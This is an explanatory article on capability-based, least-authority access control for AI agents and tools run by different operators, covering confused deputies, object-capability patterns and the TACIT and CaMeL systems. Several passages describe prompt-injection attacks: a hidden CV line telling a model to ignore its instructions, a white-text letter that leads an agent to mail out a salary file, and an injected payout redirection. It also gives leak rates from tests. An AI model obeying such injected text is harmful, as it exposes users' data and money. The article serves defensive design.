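# Least-authority access control for AI agents and tools run by different operators

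## What are capabilities, least authority and ambient authority?

Least-authority access control is the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires. Few AI agents work this way at present. An agent that has to read one file can often read all of its user's files, and delete them as well. One way to narrow that access is the capability, an unforgeable reference or token that both names a thing and permits its use. A program that holds a capability to one document can open that document, and the capability gives it no way to reach any other. The usual arrangement in today's systems is ambient authority: access comes from who the caller is, so naming a thing is enough to use it. (AI researchers also use "capability" for a model's skill, which is a separate meaning.)

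### Agents, tools and the protocol between them

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds an objective and a set of credentials to the definition, and points out that agents reach files and services through access controls designed for people and ordinary software.

A tool is a function or service that an agent can call, such as a file store, a mail sender or another agent. The model receives a written description of each tool and calls one by emitting a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the request and returns the result to the model as text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools that appeared in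 public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, tool or machine and controls its software and keys. A single task may involve several operators. Surapani and colleagues note that the user who wants the work done, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different parties.

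The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The application that contains the model connects to a server, which offers tools. In a sample request published with the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". The project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's own directory listed more than 950 servers, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP has authorisation rules, but according to the project's specification, the protocol cannot itself enforce principles such as user consent, so whoever builds the application and the server is responsible for enforcing them.

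Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that steers it toward an attacker's goals. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This can work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers have reduced the success rates of these attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on attacks through chat and 3.77% when the attack was in content the agent processed. For Anthropic's Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based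 prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test. Even low rates matter when an attacker can plant the same text in thousands of documents.

### Who the caller is and what the caller holds

In most systems, each file or service has an access control list of the accounts that may use it, and the system checks the caller's account against that list. In a capability system, the caller instead presents a reference to the file or service, and holding that reference is the permission to use it.

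Access lists and capabilities can both be read from a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell records what that user may do with that file. An access list is one column, and a user's set of capabilities is one row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common inference that the two methods are therefore equivalent. An access list is stored with the file and identifies users, so a user needs a separate way to refer to the file, normally a file name, which carries no permission. A capability is held by the user, and it both refers to the file and carries permission to use it.

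Access control lists also have to name the users, and administrators can only keep the names up to date if they change slowly. In practice, administrators list accounts, and every program a person starts shares that person's account. In a capability system, each running program can have its own set of references.

Account-level entries suit agents badly. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observe that some agents exist for only a few seconds, so creating a list entry for each one is impractical. They expect an MCP server to use a longer-lived identity instead, such as the account of the person who gave the agent its task, which lets the agent do everything that person can do.

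Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. For example, when a Unix program opens a file, it passes the file name to the operating system without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

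Two Unix commands with the same result show how much turns on this. The comparison comes from a 2003 paper by Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*. The first command is

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

Here the shell, the program that interprets what the user types, hands `cp` two strings of characters. `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any two names, `cp` must be able to read and write whatever the user can read and write. As long as it receives names, its least authority is the user's entire file authority. The second command is

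`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

This time the shell opens both files first and gives `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to open files. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other, and never looks anything up. An ordinary Unix system still runs `cat` with all the user's authority, but `cat` doesn't use it. A stricter system could remove everything except the two descriptors and the copy would still succeed.

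Least authority, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task needs, therefore depends partly on how programs receive their arguments. Miller and Shapiro use Solitaire as a familiar example of a program that breaches the principle. The game needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file to save the game. On a conventional desktop, it can also search the player's e-mail and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules.

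### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission, which is what it may do directly to the things it can access, from its authority, which includes every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. A list of the references a program holds is therefore not enough to determine its authority.

In their example, Alice and Bob are two programs. Alice has permission to read the file `/etc/passwd` and to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob lacks permission to read the file, but he has authority to read it through Alice. That authority depends on Alice's permissions and on how her code behaves, so checking only Bob's permissions would miss it.

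The older term "least privilege", from Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, doesn't specify whether to minimize permission or authority, a difference Miller and Shapiro consider enormous. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions of both. In an object-capability system, programs affect one another only by sending messages on references they hold, so the pattern of references sets an outer limit on the authority a program could ever obtain.

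### The confused deputy

Separating names from permissions causes a particular kind of accident. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes one from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and a customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics about how people used the programming language and save them in a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records in a file called BILL.

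One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The operating system did not consider the customer's own access, because the compiler's licence was enough.

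Hardy considers the obvious fixes. Having the compiler refuse every file name in SYSX would block people with good reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to update it whenever another sensitive file was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or its invoker's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

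He concluded that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to keep their authority separate. In the capability version, the compiler holds a reference to STAT, and the customer supplies another reference for the debugging output. A customer without access to BILL can't supply a reference to it, and the file's name alone doesn't grant access.

An agent can be in the same position as the compiler. For example, a manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's letter and gives it the credentials for her mailbox and her documents. The letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest salary file to an outside address. The model emits one call to fetch the file and another to mail it. Both services check the credentials, find them valid and comply. The supplier, who had no access to the salary file, got it through an agent that did. Surapani and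 colleagues classify prompt injection in general as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority.

Common kits for building agents limit which tools a model can call but do not, by default, check whether the particular values in a call are authorised before running it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found this in an audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, where "capability" means a tool available to the agent. In a demonstration with a mock merchant account, a fixed model output contained a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's ordinary path made the change.

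Mellafe Zuvic also reports that when the injected text presented the action as part of the user's task, twelve cheaper models attempted such calls in an average of 60% of trials, and fifteen flagship models in an average of 19%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, so the rates don't measure real breaches. They are still far above the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which suggests that any single figure depends heavily on the model and the attack.

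An agent also makes a different mistake from Hardy's compiler, which could not tell whose authority it was using. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the agent's confusion as being about the user's intent, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from instructions in a page it has fetched. A better way of handling authority was a complete fix for the compiler. David C argues that language models have no comparable fix, calls them "inherently confusable", and advises builders to limit what a misled system can do.

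### What capabilities cure and what they leave

Suppose the manager's document service accepted only references, and the agent held a reference only to the supplier's letter. The hidden line could still mention the salary file, but the agent would have no reference to fetch it with. Miller and colleagues make the general point that when designation (saying which thing is meant) and permission are inseparable, the attack in which someone designates a resource they should not reach "simply cannot occur".

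In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal programming language to examine how far that protection extends. They count a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every item the attacker wants to overwrite, the attacker either cannot influence its final contents or could have written the same contents there directly. Capability rules stop the attack on the compiler because the attacker would need a reference to the billing file before passing one on.

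Rajani and colleagues then consider a deputy that holds a reference to a protected record and copies into that record whatever it finds in a place the attacker can write. The attacker designates nothing, but the deputy uses its own legitimate reference to write the attacker's value into the record. They compare this to an attack on a database through a web server. Capabilities alone rule out every such case only if the deputy never holds a reference to a protected item that the attacker wants and cannot write, and they concede that a language with that restriction is useless for almost all practical purposes.

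Most useful agents resemble the deputy with the protected record, because they hold references and outside text influences how they use them. An agent that is allowed to write one report can write a false one if its source material contains instructions to do so. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Capabilities reduce what an injected instruction can reach, but they don't make the agent harder to mislead.

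### A translation job with three operators

Ana needs one contract translated. Her assistant, an agent run by operator A, hires a translation agent run by operator B. The contract is in a document store run by operator C, and the translation must be saved in the same store. Ana will pay at most 40 euros. The operators are separate companies, and none of them controls another's machines.

The quickest way to get the job done is for Ana to give the assistant her store login and payment details, and for the assistant to pass B those credentials. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. They contrast it with delegation, in which the giver can revoke each grant separately and attribute its use to the receiver. They illustrate impersonation with a nightclub that admits each member by a personal secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member cannot shut the friend out without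 changing it, and the club cannot tell which of the two came in.

| Party | What the job requires | What follows if Ana shares her credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant (operator A) | Power to pass on read access to the contract and write access to one new file; power to commit up to 40 euros | It can read, change, delete or share every document Ana has, and spend whatever her payment details allow |
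| Translation agent (operator B) | Read access to the contract; write access to the new file; one payment of at most 40 euros | It gets the same access as the assistant, until Ana changes her credentials |
| Document store (operator C) | A way to check that each request for the contract or the new file carries a valid grant | It gains no documents, since it already stores them, but it cannot tell B's requests from Ana's or shut out B alone |

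If B holds Ana's credentials, a sentence hidden in the contract could make the translation agent access her other documents or her bank balance. If B holds only the permissions the job requires, the same sentence can't do either. It could still make the agent mistranslate a liability clause, because the agent has to be able to write the translation. Permission to read the contract also gives B some authority that Ana may not want it to have. Like Alice with the password file, B can send the text to anyone it can reach, and limiting B's access to the store doesn't prevent this.

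## How can references alone limit what a program does?

If the translation program ran on Ana's own computer instead of operator B's machines, she could limit what it can reach. The object-capability model lets her do this by controlling which references the program holds, without a list of accounts or forbidden actions. The model assumes that everyone involved relies on a single platform, meaning an operating-system kernel or language runtime.

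### The rules of the reference graph

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a running system as a graph in which the nodes are objects and the arrows are references. An object combines code with state, which is a collection of references to other objects. It acts only when it receives a message, and it can affect other objects only by sending messages along references it holds. A message can carry references as arguments, so the graph changes as the system runs.

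Numbers and text also count as objects, but any program that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is somebody's private key. Data therefore provide only information, not access. Miller uses "capability" to mean a reference to anything other than data.

An object can come to hold a reference to another object in four ways:

- Initial conditions: it held the reference when the system started.
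- Parenthood: it created the other object, and the creator receives the only reference to a new object.
- Endowment: its own creator held the reference and built a copy into it.
- Introduction: a third object, which held references to both of them, sent it a message containing the reference.

In the object-capability model, a program can share something only if it holds references to both that thing and the recipient. A program that creates a file can therefore share it only with objects it can already reach, whereas many access-control systems let a file's creator open it to anyone. Miller notes that Lampson's influential 1974 description of capabilities left out the need for a reference to the recipient, and argues that capabilities could not confine a program without this requirement.

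Ordinary object-oriented languages come close to these rules, but a secure platform must also block some ways around them. A program must not be able to forge a reference. C++ allows this because a program can convert an integer into a pointer and so try any address in memory. A program also must not be able to read another object's private state, because it could then take the references it found there without an introduction.

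Programs also must not share global variables that they can change. In Java, one class could store a reference in such a variable and another could read it, even though neither held a reference to the other. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, allows global variables only if no code can reassign them or change their contents.

### What a program can ever reach

If two groups of objects start with no references between them, they stay separate for good. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Creating an object can't produce the first reference between the groups, because the new object belongs to its creator's group and the creator can give it only references that stay inside that group. An introduction can't produce it either, because the introducer would need references into both groups, so one of its own references would already have to cross.

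In the following graph, each line shows an object on Ana's computer and the objects it holds references to:

```
Desk       -> Translator, Contract, Draft, Archive
Translator -> Contract, Draft
Payroll    -> Mailer
```

Desk is the program Ana works through, Archive holds her other documents, and Mailer can send messages to the outside world.

If Ana knows nothing about how this code behaves, she has to assume that every object passes on every reference it can. Desk might give Translator its reference to Archive. Translator might send Contract a reference to Translator, so the direction of an arrow doesn't limit access either. All five objects in the first two lines could become connected. But no arrow joins any of them to Payroll or Mailer, so Translator can never send mail through Mailer, whatever its code contains or someone has hidden in the contract.

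Ana can establish a tighter limit if she knows how some of the objects behave. Suppose Desk never passes on its reference to Archive, and Contract and Draft accept and return only text. Translator then cannot obtain a reference to Archive. But it may still have some authority over Archive. If Desk files every finished draft there, Archive will store text that Translator wrote.

Miller expresses these limits as sets of pairs, where a pair such as (Translator, Archive) means that the first object can affect the second. EA, for eventual authority, contains the pairs that will actually occur. TA is the bound that follows from the topology of the graph alone, and BA is the bound that also uses the known behaviour of some objects. They are related as follows:

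EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Computing EA is intractable because it depends on what every program will do. TA is easy to compute, and BA takes more work but excludes more pairs. A pair missing from either bound is also missing from EA, while a pair in both may or may not be in EA. In Ana's graph, TA excludes (Translator, Mailer) but includes (Translator, Archive). BA excludes the second pair only if Desk neither shares the reference nor copies drafts into the archive. Checking only who holds a reference now would be quicker but unsafe, because it would miss indirect access like Bob's to the password file.

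Some access-control systems don't allow even the easy calculation. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in the 1970s that some rules for changing permissions make the problem undecidable, meaning no procedure can always give the answer. Miller points out that readers often mistake this for a result about all systems.

### The kernel or runtime underneath

The trusted base has to enforce the rules of the graph correctly, or every limit fails. KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial applications from 1983, is an early example. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) explains that the system kept capabilities, which it called keys, apart from data. It stored code and data in pages of 4,096 bytes, and keys in separate nodes with sixteen slots each. To use a key, a program gave the kernel a slot number, and the kernel looked up the key and delivered the program's message.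 A program could write any bytes into a page, but they would never work as a key.

The KeyKOS kernel had 25,000 lines of assembler code. Security also depended on another 25,000 lines outside the kernel, including the code that allocated storage and authenticated users. *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (Murray, 2010) lists seL4, a later and deliberately minimal kernel, among the systems that implement the model.

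A memory-safe programming language can do the same job through its compiler and runtime, which prevent a program from making up pointers or reading another object's private state. The control is also finer, because a language can give each object inside a process its own set of references, while an operating system usually gives one set to the whole process.

Miller describes the platform as a central point of failure for every program running on it. That is a good reason to keep the platform small and to write particular restrictions as ordinary objects on top of it. A bug in Ana's own restriction then puts only the people who rely on that restriction at risk.

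### Facets, Caretakers and membranes

A bare reference gives full and permanent use of an object. To grant less, a program creates a second object that holds the original reference and forwards only some messages. It then hands over a reference to the second object.

The simplest case is a read-only facet:

```
readOnly(file):
    return object {
        read(): return file.read()
    }
```

Desk can call `readOnly(Contract)` and give Translator the resulting facet. Translator can read the contract through the facet, but the facet has no method for writing, and Translator can't extract the reference to Contract inside it.

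The facet is safe only if whatever `read()` returns is safe to share. Text is harmless in this respect, but reading a folder might return a full reference to a file, which Translator could then change. KeyKOS had this problem with its fetch keys, which a program could use to take an ordinary key out of a node and then modify something lower in the tree. The designers added the sense key, which weakens each key that a program fetches through it, so everything further down is read-only too.

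Withdrawing access requires a forwarder with a switch. Redell described this pattern, the Caretaker, in 1974:

```
makeCaretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    caretaker = object {
        on any message m:
            if enabled: return target.m
            else: fail
    }
    gate = object {
        disable(): enabled = false
        enable():  enabled = true
    }
    return caretaker, gate
```

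Desk gives Translator the caretaker for Draft and keeps the gate. During the job, the caretaker forwards every message. When the job is over, Desk calls `gate.disable()`, and Translator's reference no longer does anything.

Disabling a caretaker does not revoke direct references that its target has already returned through it. Suppose Desk lends Translator a folder of earlier translations through a caretaker. When Translator requests a document, the folder returns a direct reference to the document, which the caretaker passes on. After Desk disables the caretaker, Translator can no longer use the folder but can still use the document.

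A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it in either direction:

```
makeMembrane(target):
    enabled = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object {
            on message m with arguments a:
                if not enabled: fail
                return wrap(x.m(wrap each item in a))
        }
    gate = object { disable(): enabled = false }
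    return wrap(target), gate
```

Now the document reaches Translator in its own wrapper, and one call to the gate disables both the folder and the document. Arguments need wrapping too, because Translator could otherwise send the folder a reference to Translator and receive unwrapped references through it. Data passes through unwrapped, and Desk cannot take back text that Translator has already read.

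Several parties can use these patterns without coordinating. Translator could put its own membrane around Draft before lending Draft to a spelling checker, and later cut off the checker's access. Desk's restriction on Translator would still work, and Desk would not need any information about the checker.

### Confining a program by building it

Membranes limit what Translator can do with the objects it receives from Desk, but they don't show whether Translator already has a reference to something else, such as a connection to the company that wrote it. In 1973, Lampson described this as the confinement problem, which is how a customer can use a program from an untrusted supplier and be sure that it won't leak the customer's data.

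Miller and Shapiro compare the solution to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless. The buyer may doubt its arithmetic, but can see that no wires run from it to the manufacturer. In a capability system, references take the place of the wires, and a factory lets the customer check that there are none:

```
makeFactory(code):          # code is plain data
    return stamped object {
        new(references): return load(code, references)
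    }
```

The supplier passes its program's code to `makeFactory` and gives the resulting factory to Ana. Only `makeFactory` can apply the stamp, so Desk can check that the factory is genuine. A genuine factory contains code and no capabilities. Desk then calls `new` with a read-only facet for Contract and a reference to Draft. The platform's loader combines the supplier's code with Ana's references to create Translator, which starts with only those two references. By the rules of the graph, Translator can reach the supplier only if something it can already reach introduces them.

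The supplier gets some protection too, because the factory gives Ana no way to read or alter the code. But both sides must rely on the same platform. If the supplier offers Translator as a service already running elsewhere, Ana can't tell what it is connected to.

The loader must also give the new object nothing beyond the references in the call. Miller calls this loader isolation and says many systems violate it through "magic names", which let code obtain authority that its creator never supplied. In Java, loaded code can always name system classes, some of which provide authority. A Unix program can make system calls that reach well beyond what its parent program chose to pass on.

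KeyKOS used factories in practice and allowed exceptions called holes, which were keys that let the new program affect something outside its compartment. Before using a supplier's factory, a customer could have a factory of their own inspect it for holes. Rajunas and colleagues describe a dishonest factory that contains a key to its owner's storage allocator, so its programs can save copies of the customer's data there. The inspection finds the key and rejects the factory.

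With confinement in place, a customer can enforce one-way communication. Military systems need this for the *-properties, rules under which a program with secret clearance may send information to one with top-secret clearance but may not receive any in return. A data diode provides the channel:

```
cell = 0
writer = object { write(n): if n is an integer: cell = n
                            else: fail }
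reader = object { read(): return cell }

low  = factory.new(writer)
high = factory.new(reader)
```

The program `low` can write integers, and `high` can read them. Neither has a reference to the other, and `low` can't read back what it has written.

### The dispute over confinement and revocation

From the 1980s on, several security researchers argued that capability systems could not enforce such policies. Miller and Shapiro trace much of the argument to a 1984 paper by Boebert, which described an attack on one-way channels. In the diode example, `low` sends a reference to the writer instead of a number. If the reference comes out at the reader, `high` can use it to send top-secret information back down.

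Kain and Landwehr made essentially the same claim in 1987. In 1989 Gong wrote that Boebert had made clear that an unmodified capability system could neither enforce one-way flow nor solve the confinement problem. In 2003 Boebert described his original paper as "no more than an offhand remark" and deferred to Kain and Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, Kain and Landwehr's only support for the claim was Boebert's paper.

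In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell raised a different objection, that delegation is trivial and revocation is infeasible when capabilities are unforgeable references.

Miller and Shapiro replied that these analyses looked only at the arrangement of permissions and ignored the behaviour of programs placed in between. Boebert's attack fails against the diode because the diode's code makes the writer accept integers and reject references. The graph alone doesn't rule the attack out, since the diode holds a place where `low` could leave a reference for `high`. In Miller's notation, the reverse flow is inside TA and outside BA.

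The objection about revocation has the same answer. When Desk disables a caretaker for Draft, Translator's permissions don't change. It never had a reference to Draft, and it still has its reference to the caretaker. If we only count permissions, we would therefore conclude that Desk has revoked nothing, even though Translator can no longer affect the document.

Counting permissions can also make access look narrower than it is. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer investigating an incident should get a list of everyone with access to the compromised object. If Draft were compromised while the caretaker was still working, the list would omit Translator, which would still have access, because Desk had followed good practice and granted it less than a full reference.

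Miller and Shapiro's argument is more convincing than Boebert's on a single platform, but it depends on three assumptions. First, Ana must be able to rely on the intermediary's code. If she treats the diode as hostile, Boebert's conclusion stands. Second, the platform must keep references distinct from data. If a reference were only a string of bits, `low` could send it through the diode as a series of integers. Third, the program to be confined must arrive as code, so that the customer controls its references from the start.

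The KeyKOS designers accepted part of the critics' case. Rajunas and colleagues warn that if two programs may exchange keys, nobody can cut the connection between them afterwards. Anyone who needs guaranteed revocation must forbid the exchange or, in some cases, use an intermediary to monitor it. This is a drawback because the intermediary has to be in place before the first exchange.

Miller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to researchers' different models of what a capability is. The USENIX Security conference rejected their rebuttal in 2003, and in *Notice of New Thread*, Miller (2003) invited a mailing list to discuss "our failure to convince".

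### Covert channels

Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, which are ways of signalling through side effects such as delays. Ana's factory shows that Translator has no reference to the outside world, but Translator might still be able to signal to another program on the same computer by keeping a shared component busy.

Rajunas and colleagues found such channels in KeyKOS. A program could time its access to a shared page to try to infer whether another program had already loaded it into memory. It could also watch whether a shared service was busy. Other activity on the machine tended to obscure these signals. The designers thought giving programs a virtual clock would close the channels. IBM had built that change experimentally but did not sell it.

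The data diode also has a covert channel. Murray examined the diode with a model checker, a tool that searches the possible sequences of events in a model for one that breaks a rule. The model let `high` and `low` behave in any way the capability rules permitted, with all objects running concurrently. The checker confirmed that `low` could not receive top-secret data in a message. But the diode handled only one request at a time, so it did not accept a number from `low` while handling a read by `high`. `high` could therefore signal `low` by choosing when to read.

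Murray corrected the design by putting a separate forwarding object in front of each end, so both could accept calls at the same time. The checker then found no covert channel in the model. Even the original design passed a weaker test for platforms where a sender can't tell that the receiver is refusing its message. Whether this channel exists therefore depends on how the platform delivers messages, which the four rules for obtaining references don't specify.

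### What the machine-checked proofs cover

In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), Swasey, Garg and Dreyer proved several of the patterns correct in a small programming language with functions, changeable memory and concurrent threads. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The proofs call a value "low" if no code can extract a direct reference to private memory from it. The number 2, for example, is low. A function is low if it returns only low values whenever outside code gives it low values. The read-only facet is low if reading the underlying memory always yields a low value. Fetch keys in KeyKOS failed to meet this same condition, and sense keys were designed to meet it.

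The main theorem concerns a property called robust safety. It applies to programs that contain assertions, which are checks that some statement about the program's private memory is true. If a proof shows that a program's assertions hold when it runs by itself and that it returns only low values, those assertions will also hold when it runs inside any other program written in the language. The surrounding program may be hostile, but it can't contain assertions of its own or start with references to existing memory.

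In the simplest example, a program stores the number 2 in a private memory cell and gives out two functions, one that reads the cell and one that asserts that it still contains 2. The theorem guarantees that no outside code can make the assertion fail.

Swasey and colleagues proved that trusted code using the Caretaker can choose a condition that will hold whenever access is enabled. Their example is a cell that must contain an even number whenever outside code can read it. The trusted code disables access, writes 1, writes 0 and enables access again. Outside code can call the functions behind the Caretaker in any order and will never read an odd number. The proof requires each of those functions to preserve the condition, so there is no guarantee if a programmer wraps one that doesn't.

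They also verified a membrane that replaces references to private memory as they cross it, including references inside pairs and functions. One version gives outsiders a shadow copy of each private cell, and the trusted code can inspect that copy before accepting a change. Unlike the revocable membrane above, which is meant to cut off access, this one is meant to protect private memory.

These theorems establish integrity: outsiders can't corrupt private state. They don't establish that a confined program keeps a secret, and they don't cover the factory or data diode patterns. Swasey and colleagues also leave aside the properties of the reference graph itself, which they consider important but separate. They credit Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens with formalizing those properties in earlier work, and say that applying their own method to realistic languages will need more research and better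 automation.

A proof about a design also does not show that the platform implements it correctly. Shapiro (2004) reported that the confinement mechanism of EROS, a later capability operating system, was verified, but that its implementation was not and would not be. A kernel bug that let a program forge a reference could therefore defeat confinement in EROS without contradicting the proof.

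## How is one operator's agent held to the references it was given?

On Ana's own computer, the platform could give Translator its references directly, because Translator was ordinary code. A language model can't hold a reference, because it only outputs text. Other software turns that text into actions, so any limit on an agent has to take effect at that step.

Operator A runs Ana's assistant on its own machines, so it can choose the trusted base. Suppose it wants the assistant to read the contract, write one new file, make one payment and do nothing else. It could require the model to write its actions as programs in a language whose compiler rejects any program that would exceed those permissions. Or it could let the model make ordinary tool calls and put a gateway between the agent and the tools to check each call and forward or refuse it.

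### Types that list what code can reach

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that enforces the limits through the programming language. The agent sends a short Scala 3 program to an MCP server, which compiles it and runs it only if it passes the compiler's checks. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through a library that the operator supplies.

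In most languages, a type describes the form of a value, such as text or a whole number. The version of Scala in TACIT also records which capabilities a value might use, in a list called a capture set. A function that takes some text and writes it to a file `f` has this type:

`String ->{f} Unit`

`String` is the input, `Unit` means the function returns nothing of interest, and `{f}` is the capture set. Like Miller's bounds on the reference graph, a capture set may include capabilities the function doesn't use, but it can't omit any that it does. The compiler works out the sets and rejects code that uses a capability missing from its type. A function with an empty capture set is pure, so it can compute a result but can't write a file, send a message or cause any other side effect. Its type has a plain arrow, as in `String -> String`.

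These checks would fail if a program could hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT therefore compiles agents' programs in a "safe mode" that bans unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own parts while it runs.

File access lasts for one block of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/work"): fs =>
    fs.access("contract.txt").read()
```

The library creates the reference `fs` for the block, refuses any path outside `/work`, and invalidates `fs` when the block ends. The compiler rejects any program that returns a function that would use `fs` after the block ends, because the function's capture set would have to include `fs`, which is not defined outside the block.

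This also fixes a weakness of the Caretaker, which could not revoke access to documents a folder had already returned. In TACIT, a file handle obtained through `fs` has `fs` in its capture set, so it can't leave the block either. Text the program has read can still leave the block, as it could with a membrane.

The agent's program names the directory it wants. Scoping stops the resulting reference from spreading, but the operator still has to decide which directories an agent may request. In one of Odersky and colleagues' examples, the operator instead supplies an environment with one document database and one output file. This is closer to how Ana's factory gave Translator two references.

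### Working on a secret without seeing it

In the same example, which resembles Ana's job, a user wants an agent to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes without sending their text elsewhere or obeying instructions hidden in them.

TACIT returns the text of a protected file inside a container of type `Classified[String]`. The agent's program can't open the container, but it can pass in a function through a method called `map`:

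`map(f: T -> U): Classified[U]`

The container applies the function to its content and puts the result in a new container. Because the arrow is plain, `map` accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)          // accepted
secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

The second function writes the secret to a file, so its type is `String ->{f} String`. The compiler rejects the function before any of the program runs, whether the model wrote the line by mistake, because of a prompt injection, or at the user's request.

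Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model that drives the agent as a possible attacker, along with all the code it submits and all the outside text it reads. They trust the compiler, the library, the runtime and, optionally, a second model that runs locally. The agent's program can send a classified document to the local model with a prompt such as "summarise this", and the answer comes back classified. When the program prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the text, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`. Classified values remain available in later turns of the conversation, even though any file access from earlier turns has expired.

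With this arrangement, Ana's assistant could produce a translation without the cloud model reading any of the contract. A sentence hidden in the contract could still spoil the translation, but it would reach only the local model, which has no tools. The operator must make sure that the local model keeps nothing from one request to the next, because the type system can't check that.

### Leak tests and ordinary work

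Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of API keys, a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these requests asked for the secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. They ran all 131 trials on each of two models, with and without the protective types, and counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output. They measured task success only on the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

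| Model | Secure, types on | Secure, types off | Tasks done, types on | Tasks done, types off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the types, Sonnet resisted every injection but leaked secrets in two of the pretext trials. MiniMax leaked in three injection trials and in eight of the 11 malicious ones. Sonnet leaked too rarely for the test to show much improvement. Even 131 trials without a leak are weak evidence on their own, since a system that leaks in 1% of trials would pass more than a quarter of the time. The compiler's rule is better evidence because it also applies to untested programs.

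Sonnet completed more tasks with the types on. Odersky and colleagues suspect their setup caused this, because without the types Sonnet often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Odersky and colleagues also checked whether writing Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did slightly better with TACIT than with standard tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, averaged over ten runs of each task. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software faults, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five faults. They credit the gains on τ²-bench to clearer descriptions of the tools' results and to the compiler's error messages. A typed language with no security features might bring the same gains, so these results show that TACIT's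 security features do little harm to performance, but not that they improve it.

### CaMeL and the ported AgentDojo tests

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also has a model write its actions as a program, but checks the program while it runs. One model turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python. Another model extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels before each tool call. A sentence in Ana's contract can't add a step to the plan, and the interpreter can refuse to mail anything derived from the contract to an outside address.

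Odersky and colleagues object that the labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. They also point out that CaMeL's plans can't define their own functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features inherited from Python, such as dynamic typing, make the plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language.

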